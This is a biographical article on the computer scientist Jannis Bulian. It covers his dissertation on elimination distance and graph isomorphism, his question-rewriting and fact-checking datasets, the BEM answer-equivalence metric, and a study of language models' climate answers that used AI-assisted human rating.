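# Jannis Bulian: a research career from graph algorithms to the evaluation and oversight of language models

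## Education and doctoral work on graph algorithms, to 2016

Jannis Bulian is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who works on evaluating and improving large language models. These are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which also enables them to answer questions and write. Bulian previously worked in theoretical computer science. He submitted his Cambridge dissertation on graph algorithms in February 2016 and joined Google Research later that year.

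At Google, Bulian first worked on question answering, the task of having a system answer questions posed in ordinary language. The computer-science bibliography dblp, on its page *Jannis Bulian*, lists a first paper on the subject from 2017, a 2022 study of when two differently worded answers are equivalent, and a 2023 study of language models' output on climate change. In 2024 Bulian co-wrote, with ten others, a study of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or machine, accurately judge the work of a more capable AI system.

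### Education

Bulian holds a BSc in Mathematics and Computer Science from Imperial College London and an MSc in Mathematics and Foundations of Computer Science from the University of Oxford. Bulian's earliest publication, *Bare canonicity of representable cylindric and polyadic algebras*, is a mathematical logic paper written with Ian Hodkinson. It appeared as a preprint in 2012 and in the *Annals of Pure and Applied Logic* in 2013. Cylindric and polyadic algebras relate to first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", roughly as Boolean algebra relates to the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

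Bulian then did a doctorate at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory under Anuj Dawar, who works on the border between logic and complexity theory. A Qualcomm Research Scholarship and the EPSRC, a British research council, funded the doctorate. The laboratory published the dissertation, *Parameterized complexity of distances to sparse graph classes*, as a technical report in 2017, a year after Bulian submitted it. Its main results, in chapters 5 to 8 of ten, are based on papers that Bulian wrote with Dawar. The first appeared at a conference in 2014 and in the journal *Algorithmica* in 2016, and the second at a conference in 2015 and in *Algorithmica* in 2017. In the statement of contributions, Bulian names Dawar as co-author but does not specify who contributed what.

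### Hard problems on nearly simple graphs

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. Friendships in a social network form a graph, and so do the bonds in a molecule. Many natural questions about graphs are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The P versus NP question is whether such methods exist. It was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

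In practice, though, people solve large instances of NP-hard problems all the time. Bulian gives the example of Boolean satisfiability, the question whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The problem becomes easy when the formula has few variables or few clauses, and formulas that humans write may well have few of one or the other. Parameterized complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows introduced in the 1990s, turns this observation into a theory by measuring a second quantity $k$ of the input alongside its size $n$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time

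$$f(k)\cdot n^{c},$$

where $f$ may be any computable function and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. The last condition is the important one. An algorithm that needs $n^k$ steps is also polynomial for each fixed $k$, but with $n = 1000$ and $k = 10$ it needs $10^{30}$ steps, while one that needs $2^k \cdot n$ steps is done after about a million.

The choice of $k$ is therefore important. The dissertation studies one family of choices, which Bulian named distance parameters. These measure how far a graph is from belonging to some class of simple, sparse graphs. A problem that is easy on the class may remain manageable on graphs close to it. The simplest distance is the number of vertices that must be deleted to turn the graph into a member of the class. When the class consists of the graphs without edges, this number is the vertex cover number, one of the best-studied parameters in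 the field. Tree-width, another popular parameter, is a more complicated measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

### Elimination distance

Counting deletions is a blunt measure, because it adds up over parts of a graph that have nothing to do with one another. If a graph consists of a hundred separate pieces and each needs one deletion, the deletion distance is 100, although an algorithm could handle the pieces one by one. Bulian and Dawar's alternative, elimination distance, counts rounds, and each round may delete one vertex from every connected component. For a class $C$ that contains all subgraphs of its members, the definition is recursive:

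$$
\mathrm{ed}_C(G)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } G \text{ is in } C,\\
1+\min_{v}\,\mathrm{ed}_C(G\setminus v) & \text{if } G \text{ is not in } C \text{ and is connected},\\
\max_{H}\,\mathrm{ed}_C(H) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In the second line, $v$ runs over the vertices of $G$, so the minimum corresponds to the best single deletion. In the third line, $H$ runs over the connected components, and the value for the whole graph is that of its worst component.

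If $C$ is the class of edgeless graphs, a path of seven vertices, each joined to the next, needs three deletions to reach $C$ when vertices are deleted one at a time. The path has six edges and no vertex touches more than two of them, so at least three deletions are needed, and deleting the second, fourth and sixth vertices is enough. Elimination removes the same three vertices in two rounds. The first round removes the middle vertex, leaving two paths of three vertices, and the second removes the middle vertex of each. A path of 15 vertices needs 7 deletions or 3 rounds, and a path of 1,023 vertices needs 511 deletions or 9 rounds.

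This halving is familiar from an older parameter, tree-depth, which has the same recursion except that it continues until the graph is empty, so it needs one extra round to remove the isolated vertices at the end. In several places Bulian writes that tree-depth is the elimination distance to edgeless graphs, but the exact proposition in the dissertation is that a graph with at least one vertex has tree-depth $k$ if and only if its elimination distance to the edgeless graphs is $k-1$. The path of seven vertices therefore has tree-depth 3.

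The dissertation also gives equivalent descriptions of elimination distance that are more convenient in proofs. One builds graphs up from the class $C$. Each step allows one new vertex with edges to any of the others, and then allows disjoint unions of the results. The graphs obtained after $k$ steps are exactly those at elimination distance at most $k$. Another description splits a graph into an upper part of small tree-depth and a lower part in which each component belongs to $C$ and is attached to a single branch of the upper part. A third is a pursuit game in which the cops win once they have confined the robber to a component that belongs to $C$.

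### Graph isomorphism

The main application is to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renaming their vertices. Chemists face it when checking whether a compound is already in the literature. In practice the problem is nearly solved, as Bulian acknowledges, because programs such as nauty quickly handle most instances that come up. It is well known in theory because nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or shown it to be NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that it is NP-complete, since that would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes they believe to be distinct.

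Shortly before Bulian submitted his dissertation, László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism that runs in quasipolynomial time, $2^{(\log n)^{c}}$ for a constant $c$. The best explicit bound for Babai's corrected algorithm was $2^{O((\log n)^3)}$ until November 2026, when *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) lowered the bound to $2^{O((\log n)^2)}$. No polynomial-time algorithm is yet known for the general problem. The new bound has the same form as the simple bound from the 1970s for group isomorphism, a special case that Bulian's dissertation described as the apparent frontier for the general problem.

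In the early 1980s Eugene Luks found a polynomial-time isomorphism algorithm for graphs in which no vertex has more than $d$ neighbours, for any fixed $d$. Bulian and Dawar took these graphs as their simple class and proved that, for every fixed $d$, graph isomorphism is FPT when $k$ is the elimination distance to the graphs of maximum degree $d$. The theorem fixes $d$ because the exponent in Luks's running time, $n^{O(d)}$, grows with $d$. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz reduced the running time to $n^{O(\log d)}$, where the exponent still grows with $d$.

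The idea of the proof is clearest for plain deletion distance. Suppose that deleting $k$ vertices from each of the two graphs leaves each with maximum degree $d$.

1. A vertex with more than $k+d$ neighbours has to be one of the deleted ones, since losing $k$ neighbours would still leave it with more than $d$. Remove all such vertices.
2. In what remains, only vertices of degree above $d$ and their neighbours are worth deleting. If the remaining deletions suffice at all, there are at most on the order of $k(k+d)^2$ of these candidates.
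3. Try every choice of $k$ deleted vertices in both graphs and every way of pairing them up. For each pairing, colour every other vertex according to which deleted vertices it was adjacent to, and use Luks's algorithm to look for an isomorphism that respects the colours.

The number of combinations to try is at most $2^{O(k\log k)}$ for fixed $d$, and each takes polynomial time, so the problem is FPT.

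This search does not work for elimination distance, because $k$ does not bound the number of eliminated vertices. A graph with a thousand components can lose a thousand vertices in a single round. The algorithm instead needs a set of vertices that it can find without guessing and that every isomorphism preserves. The vertices of degree above $d$ meet both conditions, since renaming vertices does not change their degrees, but the quickest elimination may also use vertices of low degree, such as one that connects two large halves of the graph.

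Bulian and Dawar's key step is to show that one can do without the low-degree vertices. They define the torso of a graph by keeping the vertices of degree above $d$ and adding an edge between two of them whenever a path through the rest of the graph links them. If the original graph has elimination distance $k$ to degree $d$, the tree-depth of the torso is at most a function of $k$ and $d$, however large the graph is. The published bound already exceeds $10^{29}$ for $k=1$ and $d=3$, so the theorem describes how the difficulty scales with $n$ but should not be expected to yield a usable program.

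The rest of the algorithm follows a method that Steven Lindell devised for trees. It computes a canonical form, a standard copy of the graph that is identical for two graphs exactly when they are isomorphic. The algorithm tries each possible first vertex in an elimination of the torso, removes it, colours the remaining vertices to record which were adjacent to it, and treats each component in the same way. It keeps the version that comes first in a fixed ordering. The recursion ends at coloured graphs of maximum degree $d$, for which Babai and Luks had given a polynomial-time canonical form in 1983. An earlier theorem by Adam Bouland, Dawar and Eryk Kopczyński, that graph isomorphism is FPT by tree-depth, limits the number of first vertices to try.

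The new theorem extends that earlier one. It neither implies nor follows from a result of the same period, by Daniel Lokshtanov and colleagues, that graph isomorphism is FPT by tree-width. A honeycomb grid has maximum degree 3, so its elimination distance to degree 3 is zero, but its tree-width grows with its size. A path with $d$ extra leaves on every vertex is a tree, so it has tree-width 1, but its elimination distance to degree $d$ grows without limit as the path gets longer.

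### Computing the distance itself

A parameter is more useful if one can also compute it. In their second joint paper, *Fixed-parameter Tractable Distances to Sparse Graph Classes*, Bulian and Dawar gave two general techniques for showing that computing a graph's distance to a class of graphs is fixed-parameter tractable.

One of them covers elimination distance to any minor-closed class. A minor of a graph is any graph one can get from it by deleting vertices and edges and by contracting edges, which merges the two ends of each contracted edge into one vertex. A class is minor-closed if it contains all minors of its members. The planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, are one example. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour had proved that each such class has a finite list of forbidden minors that describes it, and that one can test for each forbidden minor in polynomial time.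 The graphs at elimination distance at most $k$ from a minor-closed class again form a minor-closed class, so they have a finite list too. This proves that an algorithm exists for each $k$ but does not provide one. The dissertation shows how to compute the new list from the old one, which gives an explicit algorithm whenever the forbidden minors of the original class are known.

The other technique comes from logic. Fix $k$ and look at all graphs for which the answer is yes; this is the $k$-th slice of the problem. A problem is slicewise first-order definable if one can compute, for each $k$, a sentence of first-order logic that is true of exactly the graphs in that slice. For vertex cover the sentence says that there are $k$ vertices such that every edge has one of them as an end:

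$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_k\,\forall y\,\forall z\,\Bigl(E(y,z)\rightarrow\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}(y=x_i\vee z=x_i)\Bigr).$$

A problem is slicewise nowhere dense if each slice is also sparse in a broad sense that includes planar graphs, graphs of bounded degree and every class that excludes some minor. Bulian and Dawar proved that a problem with both properties is FPT. They built on a then-recent theorem by Martin Grohe and colleagues that checking first-order sentences is FPT on nowhere dense classes. The dissertation applies the result to deletion distances, edit distances (which also count changes to edges) and tree-depth.

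Chapters 4 and 9 cover individual problems, and Bulian lists no joint papers for them. Chapter 4 places tree-depth between vertex cover number and tree-width, and shows that some problems are tractable with tree-depth as the parameter while others stay hard. The problems it studies include list colouring, in which each vertex may only take a colour from its own list. Chapter 9 includes the anchored $k$-core problem, which models how a social network unravels when people leave once fewer than $k$ of their friends remain. The task is to choose people to keep in place, within a given budget, so that a large group remains. Bulian showed that this problem is FPT with the budget and tree-width together as parameters.

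Neither general technique settled the case that the isomorphism theorem uses, elimination distance to bounded degree. The class of graphs of maximum degree 3 is not minor-closed, since contracting an edge between two vertices of degree 3 can produce a vertex of degree 4. For the logical technique, Bulian proved that the slices are sparse enough, but doubted that first-order logic can define elimination distance for any class beyond the trivial ones. The isomorphism algorithm avoids this problem because it works with the torso and does not require the exact distance.

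The dissertation left open whether an FPT algorithm can compute elimination distance to bounded degree exactly. Alexander Lindermayr, Sebastian Siebertz and Alexandre Vigny showed in 2020 that this is possible on planar graphs, and Akanksha Agrawal and colleagues extended the result to all graphs in 2021. Others applied the concept to new classes. *FPT algorithms to compute the elimination distance to bipartite graphs and more* deals with graphs whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, another class that is not minor-closed. Its references include papers that use elimination distance as a parameter for other problems, among them *Vertex deletion parameterized by elimination distance and even less* and a study of kernels for vertex cover, where a kernel is preprocessing that shrinks an input to a size that depends only on the parameter.

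## Question answering and its evaluation at Google Research, 2016 to 2022

Bulian changed fields when joining Google Research in 2016. The last of Bulian's graph papers listed in the bibliography dblp is the 2017 journal version of a paper from the doctorate. Between 2017 and 2022 Bulian co-wrote seven papers on question answering and the related task of checking claims against evidence.

Massimiliano Ciaramita co-wrote five of the seven papers, Christian Buck and Wojciech Gajewski four each, and Benjamin Börschinger and Jordan Boyd-Graber three each. Boyd-Graber, of the University of Maryland, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of this period. Michelle Chen Huebscher co-wrote one of the seven and later the 2023 study of language models' answers on climate change. Author order is weak evidence of who did what, since three of the papers list names alphabetically. Bulian is first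 author only on the last of the seven, the 2022 study of when two answers are equivalent.

Bulian also contributed to two Google software libraries for training and evaluating large language models. *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (Roberts, Chung and colleagues, 2022) lists Bulian among 25 people who made "substantial code contributions" to them.

### An agent that rewrites questions

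People who get a poor answer from a search engine usually rephrase the question and try again. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) describe a program they built to do this for the user. They presented it in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The program, which they call an agent, writes 20 versions of the user's question, sends each one to an existing question-answering system and picks one of the answers. It has no access to the system's inner workings, so in principle the method could work with any source that takes questions in words.

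Large collections of English paraphrases are scarce, so the team first trained the question-rewriting model to translate between six languages used at the United Nations, then had it "translate" from English into English. The results were poor. For the question "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" its best rewrite was "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" After further training on about 1.5 million pairs of paraphrased questions, it produced "What year did superbowl take place?"

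The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. The reward $R$ was the token F1 of the answer, a score based on how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. For a question $q_0$, the model draws rewrites $q_1,\dots,q_N$, gets back the answers $f(q_1),\dots,f(q_N)$, and shifts its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

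$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(R(f(q_i))-B(q_0)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q_i\mid q_0).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(q_i\mid q_0)$ is the probability that the model rewrites $q_0$ as $q_i$, and $B(q_0)$ is the average reward for rewrites of that question. Training makes rewrites with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The formula uses only the answers that the system $f$ returns, so the system can remain a black box. A second neural network, trained separately, then chooses among the answers by predicting which will score above the average for their question.

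The team tested the agent on SearchQA, a dataset of more than 140,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each with snippets from Google's search results. The clues are deliberately indirect, such as "This 'Father of Our Country' didn't really chop down a cherry tree", for which the answer is George Washington. The question-answering system was BiDAF, a neural network that answers by copying a stretch of the text it is given, and one of the best of its kind in 2017. On the 27,248 test questions, BiDAF scored 34.6 F1 alone and 45.6 with the agent. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 28.6% to 38.7%. People who tried a sample of the questions reached 43.9%, so the agent closed about two thirds of the gap between BiDAF and human performance.

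Most of this gain came from asking many times rather than from reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the paraphrasing model scored 42.9 F1, also with 20 rewrites and a trained network to choose among the answers. Asking with various subsets of the question's words scored 42.8. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for about 3 of the 11 points. It made a larger difference when the agent could ask only one question. The paraphrasing model's top rewrite scored 31.0, worse than the original question, and reinforcement learning raised this to 36.8.

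The rewrites that worked were poor English. In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), Buck, Bulian and colleagues compared the questions before and after training. For example, SearchQA strips the small words from a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, leaving "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The paraphrasing model turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?", and the fully trained agent into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Of the agent's top rewrites, 99.8% began with "What is name", possibly because nearly all the answers are names of some kind.

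The odd wording is useful because repeating a word gives it more weight, and cutting "influenced" to "influence" makes it more likely to match a word in the text. Search engines have used similar techniques for decades, but the agent found them by trial and error. It also produced non-words such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF could still use because it processes words letter by letter. The reward did not favour fluent English. Buck and colleagues suspected that systems like BiDAF mostly matched patterns and ranked snippets, without much understanding of the question.

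Rodrigo Nogueira, then an intern at Google, wrote *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018) with Bulian and Ciaramita. They divided the training data at random among ten models that rewrote questions, and trained another model to choose among the answers. This raised the SearchQA score from 45.6 to 49.0 F1 and cut the training time from ten days to one, with the same total computation. But when they replaced BiDAF, the model that answered the questions, with BERT, a newer language model that scored 69.1 by itself, rewriting the questions no longer improved the score.

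The next paper, *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019), studied only the last step, choosing among candidate answers. Five people and a BERT-based model did this task for real questions from Google searches, seeing at most a few words of text around each candidate. The model beat the underlying system by about 2 F1 points but did not consistently benefit from the surrounding words. The people used those words well but too often picked an answer when none was right.

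### Two datasets for fact-checking

Fact-checking systems find evidence about a claim and decide whether it supports or refutes the claim. Around 2020 the main dataset for this task was FEVER, for which annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia. These claims tend to be short and simple, such as "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming." Claims that people actually make about the climate are harder to check. In one example, a single sentence combines an accusation that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is misleading humanity about sea levels with a prediction of a new period of cooling driven by the sun.

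For *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues collected more than 3,000 such claims from the internet, half from scientifically informed sources and half from climate sceptics. Climate scientists then judged which claims were clear enough to check, which left 1,535. A program retrieved the five Wikipedia sentences it ranked most relevant to each claim, and annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. The resulting dataset has 7,675 labelled pairs of claim and evidence. By these labels, the evidence supported 655 claims, refuted 253, was insufficient for 474 and was contradictory for 153, a category that FEVER does not have.

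Annotators often disagreed about what a sentence showed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.334, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One difficulty is that claims and evidence often differ slightly. For example, the scientists accepted evidence with a somewhat different figure for a claim that the loss of Greenland's ice would raise the oceans by six metres.

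A model trained on FEVER labelled about 78% of FEVER's own claims correctly but only 39% of the climate claims. Answering "supported" every time would have scored higher on the climate claims, because this test left out the disputed ones and 47% of the rest were supported. Diggelmann and colleagues describe the model's result as slightly better than chance. The climate dataset is still used, and *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) includes it among its fact-verification tests. Markus Leippold of the University of Zurich, one of the dataset's creators, later worked with Bulian on the 2023 climate study.

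A more basic weakness of FEVER was that its false claims often contained telltale phrases such as "did not" or "incapable of", so a model could often guess the label without looking at any evidence. In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) tried to get better claims by having Google employees write them as part of a game.

In the first phase, a player gets a Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it and highlights the evidence. In the second, another player sees two claims and has to spot the false one. A correct answer is worth up to 120 points, but it loses value over time and with each piece of evidence the player requests. The lost points go to the players who wrote the claims, but they get nothing if the other player picks the wrong claim. This rewards claims that are hard to judge but possible to get right.

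The game produced 12,968 claims based on 2,254 Wikipedia pages, about half of them true. A model given only the claims labelled 61.9% of them correctly, compared with 79.1% on FEVER, so the new labels were much harder to guess from the claims alone. Given the correct evidence as well, a BERT model reached 78.1%, compared with 93.3% on FEVER. The human players chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models got wrong, and found that about half required reasoning about time or some other kind of reasoning. One claim states that animal hunts in the Colosseum continued until the 10th century. The evidence mentions hunts "until at least 523", which the reader has to recognise as the 6th century.

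### When two answers are equivalent

In 2017 the question-rewriting agent had been trained to maximise token F1. Five years later Bulian led a study of what is wrong with that score. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, observed that research on question answering relied almost entirely on two measures, exact match and token F1. Exact match gives 1 to an answer identical to a reference answer and 0 to any other. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference has $r$ words, the system's answer has $c$ words and they share $s$ of them, then

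$$F_1=\frac{2s}{r+c}.$$

When there are several reference answers, the best score counts.

If the reference answer is "five million", the answer "5 million" is correct and shares one word with the reference, so its token F1 score is $2\cdot 1/(2+2)=0.5$. The answer "six million" is wrong, but it also shares one word and gets the same score. Exact match gives both answers 0, so neither measure distinguishes the correct answer from the wrong one.

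In one of the paper's many real examples, a system was asked how NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems, are thought to be related, and it answered "P is not equal to NP". The answer gives the wrong relationship but scores 0.84 because it shares most of its words with the reference, "NP is not equal to co-NP". A sea-level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", although the two are equal. Whether an answer matches the reference can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question was what types of teachers are retiring, but not if it was about schools.

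Bulian and colleagues therefore defined a relation that takes the question and the source text into account. An answer is good in place of the reference if it

- contains at least the relevant information in the reference, and
- adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

The relation is deliberately asymmetric, so an answer that improves on the reference gets full credit, while one that leaves out something important gets none. Token F1 cannot make this distinction because its score stays the same when the answer and the reference are swapped.

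The team collected human judgments using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They ran several question-answering systems on it, set aside the answers that exactly matched a reference, and showed raters the rest with the question, the passage and a reference answer. Raters first said whether the system's answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Answers that passed both checks counted as equivalent.

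This gave 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. Exact match had rejected all of the pairs, but raters found 55% of them equivalent. The raters agreed with one another far more than the annotators of the climate claims had, with an alpha of 0.84. Token F1 is misleading as a scale, because among answers that scored above zero, the proportion rated equivalent was similar across the range.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the team trained a classifier, BERT matching (BEM), to predict them. BEM is a small BERT model with 110 million parameters, trained on 9,090 rated examples in less than five minutes. Its input is the question, the reference answer and the system's answer. Adding the source passage lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because too few of the training examples depended on it. BEM agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of the test examples. Token F1 agreed on 76.0% with the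 natural cut-off of 0.5, and on 82.9% with the best cut-off found on the training data. Exact match, which rejects all the answers in the test examples, agreed on 54.7%.

The team also used each measure to score three complete question-answering systems: XLNet and Luke, which were then near the top of the SQuAD leaderboard, and BiDAF, the system from the 2017 study, which by then ranked far lower.

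| Measure | BiDAF | XLNet | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.6 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Token F1 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| BEM | 84.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Human ratings | 83.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

BEM came closest to the human score for all three systems, but it was less useful for comparing the best two, XLNet and Luke. Human raters gave them almost the same score, while Luke was a full point ahead on BEM and about a point ahead on exact match and token F1. BEM's advantage over token F1 was larger when each question had only one reference answer, which lowered Luke's F1 by 7.7 points and its BEM score by 4.1.

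Counting equivalent answers as correct also helps when a system gives several possible answers. A statistical method called conformal prediction can make such a list long enough to include a correct answer with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, Luke needed an average of 11.3 answers per question when only SQuAD's reference answers counted as correct. It needed 4.3 when equivalent answers also counted, whether human raters or BEM judged equivalence.

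The study covered short answers in English, mostly from systems that copy their answers out of a text. Bulian and colleagues also checked BEM on 300 answers from a harder task, in which the system first has to find the relevant text, and agreed with its rating in 87% of cases. But they warned that systems that write their own answers may make up details, such as a middle name or a more precise date. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted these additions.

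### Grading answers in 2025 and 2026

Large language models write their own answers, often long ones, and researchers now commonly use other language models to grade those answers. The grading model receives written instructions, the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) calls this a standard evaluation tool and gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". "The FBI" and "F.B.I." are also correct, but text-matching rules easily miss them.

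Exact match is still used as a quick first step. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), answers to search questions count as correct if they match the reference, and a language model checks the rest. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, grades answers in the same two steps. For every model tested on it, most answers failed the direct match, so the scores depended heavily on the grading model. The researchers tried two other grading models, and the ranking of the four systems they compared stayed the same.

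These graders can be very accurate on plain factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model and a human annotator agreed on 98% to 100% of the sampled answers, depending on the type of question. Long answers are harder to grade. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, researchers had a language model grade each response ten times and found that the grades varied widely for several recurring kinds of response. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority vote of three models from different companies to limit the effect of any one grader's quirks.

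A vote among graders does not correct errors they all share. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders who see only the reference answers will mark down a correct answer that the references omit. The 2022 definition has the same limit, because it gives credit only to answers that can replace a reference. The 2026 paper cites Bulian and colleagues' work among the trained graders that agree with people better than exact match and token F1 do, and it uses such graders as a baseline. Research on small trained graders remains active. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one that takes the same three inputs as BEM but was trained on a million examples instead of about nine thousand.

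## AI-assisted rating and the move to Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2024

There is no public explanation of how Bulian's affiliation changed from Google Research to Google DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team, which was part of Google Research, with DeepMind, a separate AI laboratory under the same parent company. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, announced the merger to employees in a note published by Google DeepMind (2023). The rest of Google Research remained a separate division, according to AI News' *Google creates new AI division to challenge OpenAI* (2023).

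Bulian had the new affiliation within about six months. Google DeepMind's entry for *Assessing LLMs on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023), dated October 5, 2023, marks three authors as external, and Bulian is not among them. The 2024 version of the paper lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation of Bulian, Ciaramita, Buck and Chen Huebscher, the last three of whom had worked with Bulian on question answering. This shared change of affiliation would fit the merger, but no source shows whether Bulian belonged to the Brain team, so Bulian may have changed jobs separately.

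### Rating answers about the climate

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer et al., 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how well language models answer questions about climate change. Co-authors Mike Schäfer, Niels Mede and Nadine Strauß study science communication at the University of Zurich. Markus Leippold, who also co-authored CLIMATE-FEVER, is in the university's finance department and listed Google DeepMind as a second affiliation. Bulian is listed first of the eleven authors, but the order is random, according to a note on the first page. Bulian, Schäfer and Ciaramita are the paper's contacts.

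The 2022 work on answer equivalence compared short answers with a reference answer. A question such as whether climate solutions are too expensive has no single reference answer, so raters have to judge a whole paragraph, and they need to know something about the subject to notice what it leaves out. Fluent writing makes this harder, because people tend to trust it even when the information is poor. Unlike in medicine, there was also no standard test of climate knowledge from which the team could take its questions.

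The team used research on science communication to divide the quality of an answer into eight dimensions. Four concern presentation: style, clarity, correctness of the language, and tone. The other four, which the paper calls epistemological, concern how well the answer conveys current knowledge: accuracy, specificity, completeness, and the treatment of uncertainty. For each dimension, the rater scores a statement such as "The answer is accurate" from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). A rater who gives a 1 or a 2 also has to say what is wrong. The form lists 30 specific issues, 15 for each group of dimensions, and has a space for anything else.

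Some examples show what raters objected to:

- **Accuracy.** One answer claimed that burning fossil fuels can help to mitigate climate change "by generating electricity from renewable sources". It scored 1.3.
- **Tone.** One answer correctly said that volcanoes emit far less carbon dioxide than humans, then added a reminder that human activity drives climate change. Raters found it biased and persuasive and gave it 2.0. An answer that kept to the figures got 4.3.
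- **Uncertainty.** An answer about the climate scientist James Hansen's predictions gave a figure for sea-level rise by 2100 without any qualification. It scored 2.3.

Of the 300 questions, 100 were popular searches in the United States from 2020 to 2022, and another 100 were climate myths from the website Skeptical Science, which the team rephrased as questions. To get the last 100, the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write about 15,000 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed questions that were off topic, repetitive, too narrow or impossible to understand without the paragraph, then sampled from the remaining 5,400 or so.

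Seven models answered every question in September and October 2023: GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5, three versions of OpenAI's older InstructGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Falcon-180B-Chat. They were prompted to act as experts on climate communication and to write three or four sentences.

The 32 raters lived in 13 countries, and all had at least an undergraduate degree that involved work on climate or the environment. Before starting, they completed a tutorial and passed a test on finding the flaws in three answers. Three raters scored each answer. Raters could look things up quickly, but the team advised against extensive research.

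### How the AI Assistance works

The raters were educated but not leading experts, and they had little time for each answer. The team therefore gave them criticism written by a language model, which it called AI Assistance, and presented this as a practical protocol for scalable oversight. GPT-4 did all the model's work, whichever model had written the answer:

1. GPT-4 copies one to three key statements from the answer, word for word.
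2. GPT-4 names a Wikipedia article that supports the answer, and the program splits the article into paragraphs.
3. GPT-4 scores each paragraph from 0 to 100 according to how useful it is for checking each key statement. The program keeps the best three per statement.
4. For each of the eight dimensions, GPT-4 gets the question, the answer and a statement that the answer does well on that dimension. It must either object in one sentence or write "No Critique". For the epistemological dimensions it also gets the Wikipedia paragraphs and has to quote them in support of any objection.
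5. The rater sees the question, the answer and the objection, if there is one, but not the key statements or the full paragraphs. After scoring the answer, the rater also scores how helpful the objection was.

The instructions warned raters that the assistance might be unhelpful or wrong, and sometimes it was. GPT-4 criticised two answers about how much cows contribute to climate change for omitting ways to reduce the emissions, although the question had not asked for them. The raters still gave the more detailed answer 4.6 for completeness.

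The design let GPT-4 criticize answers but not defend them, so its assistance could lower scores but had no obvious way to raise them. Bulian and colleagues compared the design to a single-turn debate, in which one model gives an answer, another responds once and a human decides.

### Good writing, missing content

When raters had AI Assistance, all seven models except the oldest InstructGPT model scored between 4.15 and 4.58 on style, clarity and correctness of language. Scores for tone were much lower, from 3.06 to 3.41. Among the epistemological measures, accuracy ranged from 2.81 to 3.81, and no model reached 3 for completeness or uncertainty.

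ChatGPT scored highest for style, clarity and language, but lowest for completeness and uncertainty. Falcon scored highest on all four epistemological dimensions, though it was only narrowly ahead of GPT-4 on specificity.

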